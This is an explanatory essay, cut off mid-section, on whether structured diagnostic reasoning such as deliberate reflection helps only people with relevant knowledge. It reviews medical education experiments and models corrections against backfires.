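# Does structured reasoning improve diagnosis and evaluation only for people who already have expertise?

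## What structured reasoning is, and what the claim says

Structured reasoning is judging by a prescribed sequence of explicit steps rather than by first impression or unguided thought. The steps are usually to list the alternatives, weigh the evidence for and against each, and then decide. Medical teachers recommend it to help prevent misdiagnosis, intelligence agencies train analysts in it, and AI developers have their models write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers disagree about whose judgement it improves. Some, mostly in medical education, argue that it helps only people who already know the subject, because the steps cannot supply the knowledge they rely on.

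### One headache, diagnosed twice

*Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) describes a young woman who comes to a doctor's office clutching the left side of her head and says the pain started slowly. Most doctors would think of migraine at once. Suppose her notes also mention a fever and a tooth infection three weeks ago, that the pain does not throb, that bright light does not bother her, and that her neck and limbs move normally. A doctor who goes by first impression diagnoses migraine and prescribes for it, because her age, her sex, the one-sided pain and the slow onset all fit.

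Now let the same doctor use deliberate reflection, a procedure that Silvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt of Erasmus University in Rotterdam developed with colleagues. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, set out its steps. The doctor reads the case and commits to a first diagnosis. She then goes back to the case and lists the findings that support this diagnosis, the findings that speak against it, and the findings she would expect if it were true but does not see. Next she names an alternative and makes the same three lists for it, and then does so again for another. Last, she ranks the diagnoses by likelihood, and the top one becomes her final answer. For the headache, her table might look like this:

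| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine (first impression) | Young woman, pain on one side, slow onset | Fever | Throbbing, discomfort in bright light |
| Brain abscess | Headache, fever, recent tooth infection | None in the notes | Weakness in a limb, seizures |
| Bacterial meningitis | Headache, fever | Slow onset, pain on one side only | Stiff neck, discomfort in bright light |

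Brain abscess now ranks first, and the doctor orders an urgent scan. But she already knew that an infected tooth can lead to a brain abscess and that fever is a poor fit for migraine; neither fact was on the blank form. A first-year student with the same form might have left the tooth out of every column, never thought of an abscess, and kept his initial diagnosis.

### Aids to process and aids to content

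The blank form is a process aid, which guides how the user thinks about a case but adds no facts about the subject. A content aid supplies such facts, for instance a list of candidate diagnoses or a scoring rule. Many real tools mix the two, and a tool's name doesn't show which kind it is. A checklist that includes "have I considered an alternative?" is a process aid, while a checklist of the dangerous causes of headache is a content aid. A scoring rubric for essays is mostly content, since it lists what a good answer contains and how many points each part earns, though an instruction to score every criterion before adding up the total is only about process. An explanation written by an AI system is a content aid for the person reading it, even though it looks like structured reasoning, with evidence, steps and a conclusion. This is because each step makes a claim about the case, which may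 be false, and the reader hasn't carried out any of the steps.

Researchers sometimes deliberately vary how much information they supply along with the steps. In *Fostering novice students' diagnostic ability*, Mamede, Figueiredo-Soares and colleagues (2019) gave third-year medical students a blank reflection table to fill in ("free" reflection), a table that named the alternative diagnoses but left students to supply the findings ("cued"), or a completed table to study ("modelled"). The researchers hold that only the modelled version exposed students to new knowledge about the diseases. This is true of each disease's signs, but the cued table also gave a good part of the answer to a student who would never have thought of a diagnosis it named, such as aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery). A gain from cued reflection is therefore weak evidence for what the steps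 can do alone.

### Fast matching and slow checking

Psychologists often divide thinking into two types. Type 1 is associative, quick and largely unconscious, while Type 2 applies rules, takes effort and is under conscious control. In diagnosis, Type 1 thinking produces the hypotheses and Type 2 thinking checks them, according to Schmidt and Mamede (2020) in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*. Type 1 thinking can be very good. They cite studies in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy after 200 milliseconds.

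A table in *Using quantitative trait in adults with ADHD*, adapted from the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, makes the use of working memory a defining feature of the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 thinking, and lists fast and slow only as typical correlates. This matters for reading experiments, because researchers often treat time spent on a case as a sign of analytic thinking. A doctor can spend two minutes collecting reasons for the diagnosis she already favours. Deliberate reflection is a particular use of Type 2 thinking that makes the doctor consider contrary evidence and rival diagnoses.

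The fast process matches a case against a store of illness scripts. An illness script is a remembered pattern of a disease's causes, its usual signs and the people who get it. The script for brain abscess would include a recent infection nearby, a pocket of pus in the brain, and headache with fever. In an example from Lubarsky and colleagues, fever automatically calls up the abscess script, and the doctor must then weigh it against the migraine script. The slow check therefore works on diagnoses that fast recall has supplied. Medical students in their first years have few scripts to recall. Schmidt and Mamede report that these students try to explain isolated symptoms from the underlying biology because they do not yet see which symptoms belong together.

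Some parts of a script are discriminating features, findings that make one candidate answer more likely than its rivals. In the exercise from *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, physicians underline the findings that several diagnoses share and circle those that belong to only one. Whether a finding discriminates depends on which diagnoses are being compared. Fever helps to tell an abscess from migraine but not from meningitis.

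### Three things that pass for expertise

Studies that compare experts with novices most often define expertise by years of experience or rank, for example by comparing residents (doctors in specialist training) with students. Expertise can also mean general knowledge of the field, which licensing examinations test, or knowledge relevant to the specific case, such as how to tell an abscess from a migraine.

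These measures of expertise are less closely related than one would expect. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and his colleagues found that a doctor's performance on one case did not predict performance on another, a result they called content specificity. According to Schmidt and Mamede, later researchers found the same even for cases within a single specialty. A high score for general knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that a doctor knows the disease in a particular case, and years of experience are an even less reliable guide.

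In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) directly measured knowledge relevant to the case among 62 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam. Residents saw the name of a disease and then 24 findings one at a time, half of them unrelated to the disease, and had at most two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged. The researchers scored only the features that discriminate between diseases and split the residents at the median score. The two halves had practised for nearly the same time, 3.5 and 3.3 years, and rated their experience with the diseases almost identically. Yet the less knowledgeable half more often mistook a new case for a similar-looking disease they had just seen. Sorting the residents by seniority would have put all 62 in one group and hidden this difference.

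The claim about structured reasoning concerns knowledge relevant to the case at hand. Studies that compare people of different ranks test the claim only indirectly, because a student who revised hepatitis last week may know more about it than a surgeon with twenty years in the operating theatre.

### Strong, weak and rival claims

The strong claim is that structured reasoning improves accuracy only when the judge already has the relevant knowledge. The weak claim is that it improves accuracy more, the more relevant knowledge the judge has. A rival to both is the claim that novices gain more, because experts may already weigh alternatives without prompting, or their first answers may need little correction. A related finding in research on instruction is the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices can be useless or harmful to more knowledgeable people.

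Let *g*(*k*) be the gain in accuracy that structure gives a judge with knowledge *k* of the case. On the strong claim, *g* is zero or negative below some threshold of *k* and can be positive only above it. On the weak claim, *g* rises with *k*, and on the rival claim it falls. Neither the strong nor the weak claim entails the other, because the gain could level off or shrink above the threshold, and a complete beginner might still gain a little even if *g* rises with *k*. *g* could also be flat. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* attributes diagnostic errors largely to cognitive biases and not to gaps in medical knowledge. If that is right, and the steps remove the bias equally well for everyone, *g* should be roughly flat.

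Published statements come close to the strong claim but don't quite match it. In *A layered analysis of self-explanation and structured reflection to support clinical reasoning*, Chamberland, Mamede and colleagues (2020) require that a reflection exercise use cases for which the learner has sufficient prior knowledge. They add that the learner should still be building or refining illness scripts, which sets an upper limit on expertise as well as a lower one. But this is a principle for designing lessons, and the intended benefit is learning for future cases. In the experiment with the Rotterdam residents, Mamede and colleagues conclude that success in overcoming bias by further reflection "depends on having the appropriate knowledge". But they didn't ask any of the residents to follow a reflection procedure. They inferred the role of knowledge from the fact that both halves spent just under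 80 seconds on each misleading case, yet the less knowledgeable half made more of the errors. This is decent evidence that knowledge protects against a misleading resemblance, but the experiment didn't test whether the reflection table would have helped the less knowledgeable residents avoid those errors.

The claims differ on who should gain from structured reasoning, and on which cases. In the table below, "novice" and "expert" describe how much a person knows that is relevant to the case. An easy case is a typical presentation of a common disease, and a hard case is unusual or misleading.

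| | If the strong claim is true | If the weak claim is true | If the rival claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, easy cases | Some gain where they know the disease, otherwise none | Small gain | Clear gain |
| Novices, hard cases | No gain | Small gain, less than experts | Largest gain |
| Experts, easy cases | Little gain, as first answers are mostly right | Little gain, for the same reason | No gain, perhaps a loss |
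| Experts, hard cases | Gain | Largest gain | Small gain |

Easy cases are a poor test because experts have little room to improve on them. An expert who gets 95% of them right unaided can gain at most five percentage points, while a novice at 60% can gain forty, so novices could gain more whichever claim is true. Hard cases provide most of the evidence, but they need to be sorted by what makes them hard. A case can be hard because a salient finding misleads, or because the answer depends on a fact that few people know. If the strong claim is true, structure should help a knowledgeable doctor with the misleading case but should not help anyone who lacks the rare fact, however senior they are.

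Choosing between the claims also requires testing whether the size of the gain differs between experts and novices, which statisticians call an interaction. Finding a significant gain among experts and a non-significant one among novices is not enough, because small samples can easily produce that pattern when the true gains are equal.

### What improved accuracy is not

Accuracy here is the share of final answers that are right. Studies of reflection report several other outcomes that sound like it.

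One possible improvement is a longer or more varied list of hypotheses. Most of the medical students in *Using Virtual Patients to Explore the Clinical Reasoning Skills of Medical Students* reported that prompts to reassess their diagnosis helped them consider alternatives. A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but the student still has to pick it. Kuhn and colleagues built a more exact measure of the same kind. They recorded general practice residents thinking aloud and counted "contradiction units" (contrary findings, missing findings and alternative diagnoses) as a proportion of all the ideas a resident voiced. The raters did not judge whether the medical content was correct. A resident could score well with mistaken objections and far-fetched alternatives, and the researchers sensibly scored diagnostic accuracy separately.

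Accuracy is also distinct from confidence and from calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, measured all three in 61 final-year students who diagnosed pictures of skin lesions. The students who reflected ended with 49.7% correct, against 38.4% in the control group, though about half of that gap existed before anyone had reflected. Their average confidence was 64.3%, against 58.9% among the controls. The researchers calculated calibration as confidence minus accuracy, divided by 100, so zero is a perfect match and a positive score means overconfidence. The scores were 0.15 with reflection and 0.20 without. Neither the difference in confidence nor the one in calibration was statistically significant. A procedure can thus be followed by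 better answers and still leave people about as overconfident as before. People can also become better calibrated by learning to doubt their guesses, without becoming more accurate.

Self-rated reflectiveness is the outcome furthest from accuracy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Strengthening novice diagnostic problem solving through explicit metacognitive scaffolding*, tested MIND, a programme that teaches metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking), on 127 sixth-year medical students in Taiwan. The students attended a one-day workshop at the start of a two-week emergency medicine rotation, and their instructor then kept reminding them of its goals and strategies while they saw patients. Before and after the programme, they rated how often, from "never" to "always", they did things such as setting diagnostic goals and monitoring their own reasoning. Among the 106 students with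 complete answers, scores rose on all five scales by 0.98 to 1.37 standard deviations, which are large effects.

These effects are changes in questionnaire scores. There was no control group, so two weeks in an emergency department may account for some of the rise. Students who had just spent a day on the vocabulary of metacognition could also probably tell which answers their teachers hoped for. Wang and Huang acknowledge that they had no control group and no performance-based measure. They defend self-report by citing earlier work in chemistry, where scores on an inventory with the same five parts correlated moderately with what students did while thinking aloud. Even if that result carries over to medicine, it connects the questionnaire with how students reason, not with whether they reach the right diagnosis. The students interviewed real patients, and the team recorded some of the interviews,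 but it used the recordings only for teaching and then deleted them. The study did not count right and wrong diagnoses, so it can't show whether the MIND students became better diagnosticians.

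## The argument that structure needs knowledge to work on

The strong claim rests on a short argument:

1. A process aid adds no facts about the subject.
2. To replace a wrong answer with the right one, a judge must recognise discriminating features.
3. Novices lack knowledge of those features.
4. So a process aid cannot correct novices' errors.

### The patient on pravastatin

In *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (2012), Mamede, Splinter and colleagues give the example of a patient whose muscles are weak because of hyperthyroidism (an overactive thyroid gland), and who also takes pravastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Pravastatin is a statin, and statins can damage muscle, so a doctor may immediately suspect statin myopathy (muscle disease caused by a statin). The researchers call the pravastatin a salient distracting feature because it draws attention by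 strongly suggesting a particular disease but has nothing to do with the patient's present problem.

Suppose the notes also mention weight loss, a fast pulse, trembling hands and a normal level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that damaged muscle leaks into the blood. A doctor who knows thyroid disease has diagnosed statin myopathy and fills in the reflection form. She lists the weight loss and fast pulse as findings against her diagnosis, because a statin explains neither, and a raised creatine kinase as "expected but absent". These entries remind her of thyroid disease, which would explain all the findings, so she orders a thyroid test. The form made her return to findings she had passed over, which brought the right illness script to mind, but as with the headache, it added no medical facts.

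A student with the same form remembers from a lecture that statins can harm muscle. He enters the pravastatin and the weakness as findings in favour of statin myopathy, attributes the fast pulse to nerves, and leaves "expected but absent" empty because he has never heard of creatine kinase. Asked for an alternative, he suggests a slipped disc, sees that it fits worse, and returns to his first diagnosis, perhaps surer of it than before. A student who knew even less would not connect statins with muscle, so the pravastatin would not mislead him, but he would not think of the thyroid either.

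This fits what Mamede and colleagues found when they re-analysed an earlier experiment: reflection reduced the errors that distracting features seemed to trigger among residents, but not among students. However, they identified those features after the participants had answered, and they acknowledge that this cannot show the features caused the errors. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues tested that directly in *Why do doctors make mistakes?* (2014), giving 72 internal medicine residents 12 cases, some with no distracting feature, some with one at the beginning and some with one at the end. On complex cases, a distracting feature at the beginning cut the share of correct diagnoses from 43% to 18%, while one at the end had no significant effect. So an early irrelevant finding can lead doctors to miss diagnoses they would otherwise get right. The experiment compared versions of the cases, not ways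 of reasoning, and included no students, so it doesn't show whether reflection would have helped either group.

### Facts from outside the form

The first premise is true by definition, but filling in a blank form may lead someone to collect facts. *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* lists gathering additional information among the things a doctor can do in the analytical mode. If the notes don't record whether the patient has lost weight, a doctor filling in the "expected but absent" column can ask the patient.

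Doctors are often missing facts about the patient. Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein, in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, cite a review of the charts of emergency patients with abdominal pain. The reviewers found diagnostic errors in 35% of the charts and traced 69% of those errors to incomplete history-taking, wrong or unnecessary tests, or failure to follow up abnormal results. A prompt to recheck could help even junior doctors prevent some of these errors.

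Facts about diseases are harder to get. A student who looks up muscle weakness with a fast pulse may well find hyperthyroidism, and the form will then have led him to knowledge that it did not contain. But Dhaliwal (2024), in *‘This time is different’*, points out that doctors rarely have time to research questions that arise in their daily work, although he thinks a computer might supply what a doctor doesn't know. The student also has to search for the right thing, and he may leave out the pulse if he has attributed it to nerves.

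The argument therefore holds only if the judge cannot look anything up or ask anyone. That assumption is reasonable for an experiment in which participants work alone from a complete written case, but much less so for a hospital ward, where structure might help novices more than such experiments suggest.

### Errors that anyone could catch

Some errors take no knowledge of the subject to spot, such as two transposed digits or a page of notes that nobody read. Royce and colleagues describe two "red flags" that should make a doctor think again: having only one diagnosis, and having a diagnosis that doesn't explain all the data. Anyone can see whether the form lists only one diagnosis. Checking for unexplained data usually takes some medical knowledge. The student on the pravastatin case, for example, must know that statin myopathy doesn't cause weight loss. But if the laboratory marks a result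 as abnormal, a student who doesn't know what it means can still see that it's missing from his form.

People can notice that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Royce and colleagues illustrate reflection with the question of which animal causes the most human deaths. Someone who has just watched a documentary about shark attacks is likely to say sharks. On reflection, they might arrive at the correct answer, mosquitoes, but only if they know that mosquitoes spread deadly diseases. Otherwise, they might reject sharks and settle on snakes. Dhaliwal makes the same point about vitamin B12 deficiency. A doctor who doesn't know that an unsteady gait, enlarged red blood cells and white cells with too many lobes point to it won't find the diagnosis by analysis, however long they spend.

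A novice can still correct an error by luck, and when there are only two possible answers, abandoning the wrong one is enough. But switching without knowing what to switch to usually lowers accuracy. If a student picks one of four diagnoses, is right 40% of the time, and then always switches to one of the other three at random, he loses all of his correct answers and, on average, corrects a third of the 60% that were wrong, so his accuracy falls to 20%. With *n* options, random switching raises accuracy only for people whose first answers are right less often than chance, 1/*n*, which can happen on cases designed to mislead. On other cases, the premise about discriminating features holds for average accuracy, though not for every individual error.

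Noticing an error can be valuable even when the novice cannot correct it. A student who sees that his diagnosis doesn't fit the case can call a senior doctor. A study that scores only his own final answer would not measure this benefit.

### Knowledge that novices have but don't use

The premise that novices lack knowledge of discriminating features is too sweeping. Students know some diseases better than others, and they can know something without recalling it when they need it. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, explain that people may fail to retrieve knowledge from long-term memory if it is not organised around the clinical signs that should prompt its recall. A student who learned to recall signs from the name of a disease might list weakness, weight loss and a fast pulse when an examiner asks about hyperthyroidism,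 yet not think of hyperthyroidism when a patient has all three.

Deliberate reflection requires reasoning from diagnosis to findings and from findings to diagnosis. Once the student has named hyperthyroidism, he can list the findings he would expect, as the form requires. But the form also requires him to name an alternative diagnosis, which is what he finds difficult. If this explanation is right, novices should have more trouble naming alternatives than weighing them, and a list of candidate diagnoses should help them more than a blank form.

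The more defensible conclusion is therefore that a process aid is unlikely to raise the accuracy of people, whatever their rank, who can neither recall the knowledge a case requires nor obtain it while they work. The conclusion that a process aid cannot correct novices' errors is too strong.

### Biased thinking or missing knowledge?

How much the need for knowledge limits structured reasoning in practice depends on why people make mistakes. A process aid could help with most of doctors' errors if they usually have the knowledge they need but fail to use it, and with far fewer if they usually lack it. Medical researchers have argued for years about which is more common.

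On the bias account, most diagnostic errors arise when fast thinking goes wrong and slow thinking fails to catch the mistake. Its defenders include the emergency physician Pat Croskerry, the diagnostic-error researcher Mark Graber, and Royce and her colleagues. They think doctors often err despite adequate knowledge, though they do not deny that doctors can lack it. Typical biases are anchoring (sticking to an early impression) and availability bias (favouring a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind).

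The main defender of the knowledge account is Geoff Norman of McMaster University. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that errors arise in both fast and slow thinking, and come from "lack of access to the appropriate knowledge" rather than faulty processing. Pelaccia and colleagues compare the thinking processes to engines and knowledge to their fuel, and attribute errors to limited fuel rather than directly to the engines. In *From bias to knowledge*, Pelaccia, Sherbino and Wyer (2025) call the change in focus from bias to knowledge a "necessary shift".

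In their purest forms, the two accounts lead to opposite predictions. If biases cause the errors, knowledge and experience should make little difference to how often doctors err. Time pressure and distraction should cause more errors by interfering with slow thinking, and teaching doctors to recognise biases and slow down should prevent errors. If missing knowledge causes the errors, they should become rarer as doctors learn more. Time pressure should matter little to experts who recognise diseases quickly, and the remedy should be specific knowledge of the diseases.

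The evidence on experience doesn't clearly favour either account. In their 2020 experiment with Rotterdam residents, Mamede and colleagues note that earlier research found that diagnostic accuracy fell slightly with years of practice. Royce and colleagues cite an experiment with four cases that introduced contradictory information halfway through. Faculty physicians were no more accurate than residents or medical students, and the more experienced doctors tended to stick with their first impressions. These findings weaken the knowledge account less than they seem to, because years in practice are a poor measure of relevant knowledge.

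The speed of a diagnosis is not much more informative. Pelaccia and colleagues cite studies in which faster diagnoses were more often correct, and they conclude that intuition is no less reliable than analysis. But doctors also answer faster when they recognise the disease. Royce and colleagues suggest that this explains why slower answers were less accurate in one experiment with residents. If they are right, the residents took longer because they found the cases difficult, and the result is little evidence of whether thinking longer helps.

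The knowledge account's prediction about remedies has held up better. According to Pelaccia and colleagues, training in how to recognise and counter biases has not reduced diagnostic errors in tests. Royce and colleagues reply that many of the experiments are artificial and that some gave no real training in reflection. That criticism is fair, but the successes Royce and colleagues cite are mostly greater awareness of bias, more error reports and new protocols, and they concede that no one has conclusively shown that such teaching improves patient outcomes.

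### Working out the cause afterwards

Supporters of the bias account often cite reviews of real mistakes as evidence that doctors err despite adequate knowledge. In Graber and colleagues' study of 100 diagnostic errors in American hospitals, reviewers attributed only about 3% to knowledge deficits. Royce and colleagues add an analysis of over 23,000 malpractice cases. About 20% of the cases involved diagnostic error, and the analysts identified a lapse in clinical reasoning in 73% of these. They attributed only 3% of cases to a knowledge deficit. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 3% is a share of all cases, not just the diagnostic ones. If all the knowledge-deficit cases were diagnostic, they would make up 15% of the diagnostic cases.

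A bigger problem is that reviewers can see what a doctor did wrong but usually can't see why. One of Graber's cases was a patient with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, whose white blood cell count was high but stable. The doctor diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reviewers classified this as a flaw in reasoning because the doctor had read too much into one finding. Mamede and colleagues suggest that a doctor in such a case might know of the syndrome without knowing that it can present this way. A gap in knowledge would then have caused the error, but the reviewers would see only a failure to consider the right diagnosis.

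Experts also struggle to identify biases in someone else's reasoning. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a study in which Laura Zwaan and her team asked physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine to find biases in written accounts of how a doctor had worked up a case. The physicians agreed on whether a given bias was present no more often than expected by chance. They identified twice as many biases when an account's last sentence revealed that the diagnosis was wrong as when it revealed that the diagnosis was right.

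Zwaan's team chose cases with two equally probable diagnoses and no particular bias on display, so there may have been little to agree on, and the near-zero agreement doesn't show that biases are rare. The effect of knowing the outcome is more damaging. People who review malpractice claims and known errors generally know that something went wrong, so we should be especially wary of the 73% figure. The same hindsight could distort judgements about what a doctor knew, which makes reviews of past errors a poor basis for either account. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, states that biases and knowledge deficits contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree. That may be true, but reviews of past errors can't establish the proportions.

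### Experiments on bias and knowledge

Experiments avoid the problem of hindsight because researchers decide in advance what should mislead the participants. The drop from 43% to 18% in the 2014 experiment is strong evidence for the bias account, because the residents evidently knew enough to solve many of the cases they got wrong. Distractions can reduce diagnostic accuracy even when they carry no medical information. In *Diversion and deviation*, doctors watched videos of patients with common conditions. Their diagnostic reasoning was 72% accurate when the researchers added distractions such as a patient's anxiety, and 80% accurate without them.

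Other biases have been harder to produce. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports an attempt to induce availability bias in residents that failed to replicate an earlier result. In the 2020 Rotterdam experiment, having just seen a similar-looking disease did not significantly increase the expected errors across all 62 residents. An effect appeared only when the researchers took knowledge into account, and even then the increase among the less knowledgeable half fell just short of statistical significance.

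That experiment also measured knowledge after the residents had diagnosed the cases, so working on the cases could have affected their scores. Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) measured it a week beforehand in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*. They tested 68 residents on the discriminating features of six diseases and split them into higher-knowledge and lower-knowledge groups. Each resident then diagnosed six cases, three of which had a distracting feature. In one of those three, a confused patient had a family history of dementia but strong evidence of vitamin B12 deficiency.

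The groups did about equally well on cases without a distracting feature. When cases had one, the lower-knowledge residents more often gave the diagnosis it suggested. Both groups spent longer on these cases and felt less confident about them, and the groups did not differ significantly in either respect. Mamede and colleagues conclude that knowledge of discriminating features, not extra deliberation, was the main predictor of who resisted the bias. In an editorial on the experiment, Dhaliwal writes that mental shortcuts turn into biases when expertise is missing.

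This experiment can't show that the steps of reasoning don't matter. The researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so the better-informed residents may also have been better at reasoning. Dhaliwal also points out that doctors who spend equal time on a case may use that time differently. In the trial described in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, the researchers dealt with the first problem by choosing at random which diseases each resident would learn to tell apart. But neither experiment gave residents a reflection form to see who benefited from it.

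### Knowledge that is present but unused

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Schmidt, Norman and Mamede (2024), in *The influence of context on diagnostic reasoning*, review experiments on how biases contribute to misdiagnosis, including biases that "difficult" patients provoke. Royce and colleagues accept that strategies against bias are unlikely to make people who lack knowledge more accurate in the short term. They cite a study in which telling residents to reflect before answering helped higher achievers on questions of every difficulty but lower achievers only on the easier ones.

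Much of the remaining dispute is about how to classify the error a doctor makes by not recalling something they know. Royce and colleagues would call it a lapse in reasoning, while Norman and colleagues would call it a lack of access to knowledge. Either way, this is the kind of error that reflection is most likely to correct.

Suppose a doctor gets a share *f* of cases right at first, and would get a share *r* right if she recalled and used everything she knows. Leaving aside lucky guesses and outside help, a process aid can raise her accuracy by at most *r* − *f*. On the complex cases in the 2014 experiment, residents got 18% right with an early distracting feature and 43% without one. If the distraction took away none of their knowledge, *r* was at least 43%, so the possible gain was at least 25 percentage points. The possible gain might be small for a first-year student facing the same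 cases, with *r* and *f* both close to zero, and for a specialist on routine cases, with both close to 100%.

More knowledge therefore doesn't always make structure more useful. Learning which features distinguish two diseases raises *r*, but with practice the doctor starts to recognise the diseases at once, and *f* rises too. The largest gains should go to people who know the disease but have misread the case. To test this, researchers have to measure knowledge separately, as the 2024 experiment did. Otherwise they could explain any result by assuming that people had the knowledge whenever reflection helped and lacked it whenever it didn't.

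Researchers still disagree about what to teach. Pelaccia and colleagues advise supervisors in emergency departments not to teach general reasoning strategies, but also to have students state which data they used to form, rule out and rank their hypotheses. This is close to what students would write on a blank reflection form. The form is the same for every disease, so it is a general strategy too. If it helps doctors who already know the disease, the advice against general strategies is too broad.

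## When a second look raises accuracy and when it lowers it

A second look can change a wrong first answer to a right final one (a correction) or a right first answer to a wrong final one (a backfire). It raises accuracy only when corrections outnumber backfires. The limit of *r* − *f* on what a process aid can add does not account for the accuracy lost to backfires.

### Corrections against backfires

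Let *p* be the share of first answers that are right, *c* the chance that a second look corrects a wrong one, and *b* the chance that it backfires on a right one. Corrections then make up (1 − *p*)*c* of all answers and backfires make up *pb*, so the change in accuracy is

gain = (1 − *p*)*c* − *pb*

Changes from one wrong answer to another make no difference. The gain is positive when (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pb*, and dividing both by (1 − *p*)*b* gives the condition

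*c*/*b* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

The right-hand side is the odds that the first answer is right. If someone starts with half the answers right, a second look raises accuracy when they are more likely to correct an error than to spoil a right answer. At 80% right, they must be more than four times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer, and at 95%, more than nineteen times. The formula applies to anyone who answers, checks and answers again, including a language model told to check its own work.

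The values in the next table are invented, but those for the novice and the resident are loosely based on changes that researchers have observed in students and residents.

| Invented judge | *p* | *c* | *b* | *c*/*b* | *p*/(1 − *p*) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.085 | 0.47 | 0.32 | about +0.01 |
| Resident on hard cases | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 2.75 | 0.75 | about +0.09 |
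| Expert on easy cases | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 19 | about −0.004 |

The novice is twice as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one, but he still gains a point because three-quarters of his first answers are wrong. The expert corrects errors far more reliably and rarely spoils a right answer, but she loses slightly because she has so few errors to correct. A small gain or loss in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of whether novices or experts can tell a good revision from a bad one.

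Knowledge should raise *c*, as the pravastatin case suggests, and lower *b*, since someone who knows why a finding supports her diagnosis is harder to talk out of it. But knowledge also raises *p*, which leaves fewer errors to correct. Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is always half of *p* and *b* stays at 0.05. The gain then rises with *p* to a peak of about ten percentage points at *p* = 0.45, falls to zero at 0.9 and is negative beyond that. Researchers comparing students with residents might then find that the more knowledgeable group gained more, as the weak claim predicts, while researchers comparing residents with specialists on the same cases might find the opposite.

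### Right diagnoses that students listed but did not choose

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, counted how often students corrected a wrong diagnosis and how often they abandoned a right one. They gave 186 fourth- and fifth-year students four written cases of appendicitis, amoebic liver infection, colon cancer and Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder). A randomly chosen control group wrote down only the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other students filled in a reflection table that asked for either two alternatives (the "short" form) or six (the "long" form).

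| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Short form | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Long form | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment doesn't show that reflection did harm, but it does make a large benefit unlikely. Given the spread of the scores, each comparison with the control group has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. A gain of three or four points is compatible with the results, but a gain of ten is not.

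The students who filled in a table kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Of the 70 diagnoses they changed, 30 were corrections and 40 were backfires. Chance could easily produce that split if corrections and backfires were equally likely. All of the difference came from the short form, which had 16 corrections and 26 backfires, while the long form had 14 of each. These counts don't quite match the averages, because accuracy on the long form should have stayed the same but fell from 0.45 to 0.41. Calculating exact values of *c* and *b* from the counts would therefore be risky, but neither set of figures suggests a gain.

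As the last column shows, the right diagnosis was somewhere on the students' lists in 70 to 72% of cases, but they chose it in only about 42%. Part of this gap would appear no matter who filled in the form. A list that includes the first diagnosis can't score lower than that diagnosis alone, and a list of every disease in the textbook would score 100%. Lambe and colleagues acknowledge that extra guesses raise the score by themselves, and that the control students, who could give only one diagnosis, may have thought of others. The increase from 47% to 70% is therefore not evidence that reflection gave anyone better ideas.

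Still, students using the short form gave an average of 1.9 alternatives, and these included the right diagnosis in about two-fifths of the cases they had first got wrong. Random guesses from among hundreds of diseases would rarely be right, so the students must have known enough to connect the disease with the patient's signs. Students asked for six alternatives managed three on average, and the right diagnosis appeared only two percentage points more often.

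The students also chose poorly from their own lists, which extra guesses can't explain. If they had always kept their first diagnosis, they would have been right in 49% of cases instead of 42% on the short form, and in 45% instead of 41% on the long form. On these cases they could often name the right disease but not recognise that it was right, which counts against the idea that novices mainly have trouble naming alternatives. We would expect this pattern in people who know a disease's common signs but not the features that distinguish it from similar diseases. The experiment can't confirm that explanation because the researchers did not measure the students' knowledge. They also had no group of experienced doctors to show how much better an expert would choose from a list of the same length.

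Lambe and colleagues favour a different explanation. They suggest that students already reason analytically, so their "first impressions" came from much the same weighing that the form requires. This is quite possible, because the control students had no strict time limit. It would explain why the students seldom changed their minds, and if it is right, even students who know the diseases well should gain little from the form. The researchers also worried that a student who struggled to think of a sixth alternative on the long form might decide that there were no good ones and become surer of the first diagnosis. They found no sign of this, as confidence barely changed on either form.

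### Letting people choose what to change

The Irish students had to work through the form whether or not they doubted their answers. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015), 47 residents in Hamilton, Canada, decided for themselves what to reconsider. They diagnosed 16 written cases quickly, then went through the cases again and either kept or revised each diagnosis. The researchers asked them to reconsider the evidence carefully but prescribed no steps.

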